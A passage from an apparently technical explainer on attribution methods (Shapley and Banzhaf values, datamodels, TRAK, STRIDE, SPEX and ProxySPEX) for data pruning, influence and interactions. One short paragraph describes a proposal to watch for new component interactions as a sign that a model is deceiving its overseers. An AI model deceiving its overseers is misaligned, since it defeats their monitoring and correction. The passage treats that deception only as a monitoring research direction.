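| 2 (two such clusters) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The developer could delete four points without losing a cluster. Leave-one-out shows only that the isolated point should be kept, and doesn't help the developer choose among the other seven. Shapley and Banzhaf values are higher for points in small clusters, so deleting the lowest-valued points first removes the entire largest cluster in three steps. If larger clusters are more valuable because the test set contains more points like them, the Shapley values can all be equal, in which case they don't help the developer choose either.

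The ranking fails here because the developer calculates the values once and keeps using them as the dataset changes. Recalculating after each deletion would solve the problem in this example, even with leave-one-out, because the value of the last point left in a cluster would rise to 1.

Brajovic and colleagues found a similar problem in CIFAR-10. Deleting images with low Banzhaf values worked better than random deletion until about half the images were gone. After that, values estimated from 10,000 models did much worse than random, while less precise values from 1,000 models still did slightly better. More accurate estimates therefore don't guarantee better pruning.

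Their own method chooses a whole set of a given size and penalizes sets that concentrate their influence on a few test examples. The sets it chose for keeping 5%, 10% and 15% of the data weren't nested, so no single ranking of the examples could have produced all three.

### Predicting what a subset would teach

Another approach is to train models on many random subsets and fit a formula to the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, used a simple sum to predict how a model trained on subset S would respond to a particular test image:

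predicted v(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the training examples i in S.

They trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every test image, they recorded each classifier's margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the incorrect classes. They then fitted the weights θ with lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero. Training so many classifiers was practical because each took 17 seconds on one GPU and could be reused for all 10,000 test images.

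On new random halves, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99. That figure combines all the test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others. A harder test was to predict the effect of removing a chosen group of 10 to 1,280 images from the full dataset. The correlation there was 0.96, even though the formula had been fitted only to random halves.

Ilyas and colleagues also used the weights to find small groups of training images that strongly affected a prediction. For about half of 300 test images, they estimated that removing 250 or fewer chosen training images would make the average classifier get the test image wrong. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 would be enough. They retrained without the chosen images and confirmed the error in over 90% of cases. With the best of the alternative methods, which included influence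 functions, they had to remove over 600 images to change a fifth of the predictions.

The size of the random subsets affects which examples get weight. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) prove that in the best-fitting sum without a lasso penalty, each weight is proportional to the example's average effect across the random subsets. If ten examples are interchangeable, each has an effect only when the other nine are absent, so its average effect is 0.9⁹, or 0.39, in subsets that contain 10% of the data and 0.5⁹, or 0.002, in subsets that contain half of it.

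Using subsets with 10% of the training data, Ilyas and colleagues found near-duplicates of one test image that they missed with 50% subsets. For other test images, the larger subsets worked better. If a prediction depends on a few unusual training images, small subsets rarely contain them, and it is hard for the regression to separate their effect from that of the other missing images.

The main obstacle is compute. *DsDm* (2024) notes that fitting the weights directly requires training at least thousands of models, which is unrealistic for a large language model.

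### Why does a simple sum work so well?

Ilyas and colleagues had little explanation for why a sum should predict the result of training a neural network. Saunshi and colleagues offer one based on stability. They split v into a constant, a term for each example, a term for each pair, and so on, so that the squared sizes of the terms add up to the average of v². The best sum captures the constant and the single-example terms, and its error consists of all the terms for pairs and larger groups.

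Now take two random subsets that share slightly more examples than chance would produce, with a correlation of ρ between their memberships. When we multiply the two models' results and average over many such pairs, each single-example term counts only ρ times its squared size, each pairwise term ρ² times, and each three-way term ρ³ times. If the models nevertheless behave alike, the interactions can't be large. Let h be this average product divided by the average of v², so that h is 1 for identical behaviour. The interactions' share of v² is then at most

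(1 − h) / (1 − ρ²).

With ρ = 0.05 and h = 0.9, that limit is about 10%.

Saunshi and colleagues estimated interactions' share of the average of v² for 1,000 test images, and it was below 10% for almost half. These low shares don't show that the variation between subsets is mostly additive, because the average of v² includes the constant. If an image's margin averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, interactions could cause all of the variation and still make up only 1% of the total. The successful predictions of removals are better evidence that the variation is mostly additive.

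Measuring margins instead of probabilities probably helps too. In the earlier example of two neurons that feed a saturating component, the second neuron barely changes the output. But each neuron adds 6 to the output's log-odds, which are −3 with neither neuron, 3 with one and 9 with both.

Changing the scale doesn't help if the model learns something only above a threshold number of examples. Suppose it needs at least five of nine related examples to learn a pattern. In subsets that keep 90% of the data, an example matters only when exactly four of the other eight are present, which happens about 0.5% of the time. The effects of five examples add up to about 2%, but removing all five always prevents the model from learning the pattern. Saunshi and colleagues show that the gap between the summed effects and the group's actual effect can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

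### Scoring cheaper methods

Researchers also use random subsets to test attribution methods that don't require so much retraining. The test is called the linear datamodelling score:

1. Choose random subsets of the training data and retrain a model on each, usually several times.
2. Average the retrained models' behaviour on a test question.
3. Predict that behaviour by adding up the method's scores for the examples in each subset.
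4. Calculate the rank correlation between predictions and results, then average it over many test questions.

Noise between training runs lowers this score, and some tasks are much noisier than others. At the noise levels Vary and colleagues measured, perfect predictions checked against the usual five runs per subset would score only about 0.77 for the CIFAR-10 classifier, but 0.98 for BERT and 0.96 for GPT-2. The same score can therefore reflect predictions of different quality on different tasks.

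Correcting for the noise with two runs per subset was more accurate on CIFAR-10 than averaging 20 runs without correcting. Vary and colleagues can also estimate the score that the usual five runs would give, using between a fifth and a half as many training runs.

A high score doesn't show that a method can detect redundancy, though. If ten examples are interchangeable, only about one in a thousand random halves of the data lacks all ten. A method could therefore assign zero to each of the ten and still score almost as high.

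One widely used method, TRAK, replaces retraining with calculations on compressed gradients. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, show that these calculations can change the exact ranking of examples but still separate highly influential examples from weakly influential ones. Their main proofs apply to models with fewer parameters than training examples. They test TRAK against the leave-one-out effect, so even a version that matched it exactly would give low scores to duplicates.

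### Recovering many scores from few subsets

If only a few training examples matter for a given answer, it may be possible to find them from the effects of far fewer subsets than there are examples. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) treats each subset's effect as the sum of its members' effects. With K subsets and n examples, this gives K equations in n unknowns. When K is much smaller than n, many solutions fit, so the method uses lasso to find one in which most effects are zero.

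If the subsets are suitably arranged, the number needed grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the total number of examples and k is the number that matter. With 11.4 million examples, of which 50 matter, that expression is about 617. Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets at that scale.

Training a language model on 1,000 subsets would still take a lot of compute, so STRIDE simulates the effect of training on each one. It starts with one trained model and learns a small adjustment to the model's logits for each subset. The adjustment has to improve predictions on the subset's own examples while changing other predictions as little as possible. Dagli and colleagues then apply each adjustment to a test question and record how much the loss changes.

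STRIDE had linear datamodelling scores between 0.16 and 0.18 on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The best competing method scored 0.14 to 0.16 on the three smaller models and would have taken about 116 hours on the largest, compared with under 10 for STRIDE. STRIDE's results were the best in the comparison, but a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation. Training noise may have lowered all the scores.

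STRIDE also can't show whether training effects are additive, because it penalizes adjustments whose effects aren't. It has no separate term for recording that two documents are interchangeable.

### Searching for interactions

Interaction searches add terms for the joint effects of inputs. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" are positive only as a pair. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPEX* that methods which score words separately give each word a positive score and miss the double negative.

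SPEX writes the model's behaviour as a sum with one term for every possible group T of features:

v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S∩T|

The sign depends on whether the number of features kept from T is even or odd. The term for each single part is −¼ in both the OR and AND systems. The Banzhaf value is −2 times that term, so it is ½ in both. But the term for the pair distinguishes the systems, because it is −¼ for OR and +¼ for AND.

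With 1,000 features, there are over 8 trillion groups of five. SPEX assumes that only a small number of terms are large and that these involve few features. It then finds them in three steps:

1. Mask the features in carefully designed patterns. These make it possible to sort the terms into 256 buckets and calculate the total of each bucket, without knowing which terms it contains.
2. Repeat the patterns with certain features switched from masked to kept or the reverse. A term changes sign if an odd number of its features were switched. If a bucket has only one large term, the sequence of signs reveals its features, much as an error-correcting code reveals which bits of a message are wrong.
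3. Use several different sortings. Subtracting a term found in one sorting can leave a single large term in a bucket of another, which the search can then identify.

On film reviews and two question-answering tasks, SPEX predicted the results of new maskings up to 20% better than methods that score features separately. On one of the tasks, the interactions it found also matched the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer.

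Butler and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a modified trolley problem with an obvious answer, which GPT-4o mini got right only 8% of the time. A method based on Shapley values attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found an interaction among two uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the model almost always answered correctly. Replacing four unrelated words would be a useful control, but the example shows how finding an interaction can lead to an experiment that scores for individual words would not suggest.

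SPEX needs around 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this about tenfold by assuming that large interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a group of three features matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too. For film reviews and captioned images, more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one feature from a large interaction were also among the largest terms.

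ProxySPEX masks features at random and trains small decision trees to predict the model's output, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It then extracts the interactions from the finished trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The trees work less well when the hierarchy is missing. For example, if a behaviour appears when exactly one of two features is present, the pair has a large term but neither feature has one alone.

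The same method works for training data. For CIFAR-10, ProxySPEX found redundant groups of similar images and complementary groups of images from different classes. One prediction of "automobile" depended on a combination that included a sports car, a yellow truck and a red delivery vehicle. Together, these images may have helped the classifier distinguish cars from trucks. These examples are plausible, but they don't show how often such groups occur.

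Butler and colleagues measured how well Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about US history with different sets of attention heads ablated. They studied three early, three middle and three late layers, then used the results to decide which heads to keep. Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with lasso, which ignores interactions, or with the best of 5,000 random selections of heads.

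Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently. Interactions were stronger in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Those heads run in parallel, so none can affect another's output, and the interactions must arise in later computations or in how Butler and colleagues measured behaviour. Measuring accuracy could create some of them, because an answer changes only when enough evidence is removed. The researchers also replaced the heads' outputs with zero, which can cause additional damage.

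MacLeod and colleagues suggest using interactions for safety as a direction for research. A developer could record which components interact on inputs that people have checked, then look for new interactions once the model is in use. A new interaction might be a sign that the model is deceiving its overseers.

### Do these measures describe the real model?

Averages over subsets include many systems that nobody would train or run. A language model with half of its heads ablated may barely work, and a sentence with half of its words masked may mean nothing. An item's average effect in such cases can differ greatly from its effect when everything else is intact.

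In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the 118 heads outside the 26-head "Mary and John" circuit contribute 1.44 logits while the circuit is running and −1.08 once it is ablated. If the circuit is treated as one item and the other 118 heads as another, the Shapley value of the 118 heads is the average of these two contributions, which is only 0.18. The right figure for what they contribute to the intact model is 1.44.

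This is less of a problem for training data, because a classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10 is still an ordinary classifier. The successful predictions by Ilyas and colleagues also suggest that effects measured on random halves can carry over to the full dataset.

Interaction searches have a different weakness in that they may need many terms to describe a simple behaviour. Suppose any one of ten items is enough to produce the behaviour. The formula used by SPEX then has 1,023 terms besides the constant, all of size 1/1,024, so a search for large terms would find nothing. If the formula also allowed OR terms, a single OR term would describe the behaviour.

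*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) uses both AND and OR interactions, and sets out conditions under which a few of them are enough. One condition is that the network doesn't depend on very large groups of inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) supports this, finding that the top 3% to 5% of interactions closely reproduced language models' outputs on masked prompts. But with 20 features, 5% would still be over 52,000 interactions.

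A better average also doesn't determine what an item "really" contributes. In the counterweight system, part b has an effect of 0 without part a and −2 with it. Its Shapley value is −1, which isn't its effect in either case.

### Matching the measure to the question

An investigator therefore has to decide what the number is for before choosing how to calculate it.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main cost or assumption |
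|---|---|---|
| How should we divide a total effect among the items? | Shapley value | Exponentially many subsets, or sampling error |
| How much does an example usually matter in random halves of the data? | Banzhaf value | Often thousands of training runs |
| What would happen if we removed any of many possible groups? | Datamodel | Many training runs, and effects that mostly add up |
| Which few examples matter for this answer, if retraining is too expensive? | Sparse recovery | Additive effects, few important examples, and accurate simulations |
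| Which items work together or replace one another? | SPEX or ProxySPEX | Few large interactions, each among few items |
| Which component takes over when a known one is gone? | Conditional co-ablation | The investigator must choose the first component |
| Which training examples overlap? | Influence with a pairwise term | Accurate gradients and small changes to the model |

These measures are most useful for proposing groups to test. Testing a candidate group takes one more run per prompt if the group is ablated, or one more set of training runs if the model is retrained without it. Either result is valid even if the effects aren't additive or the interactions are dense.
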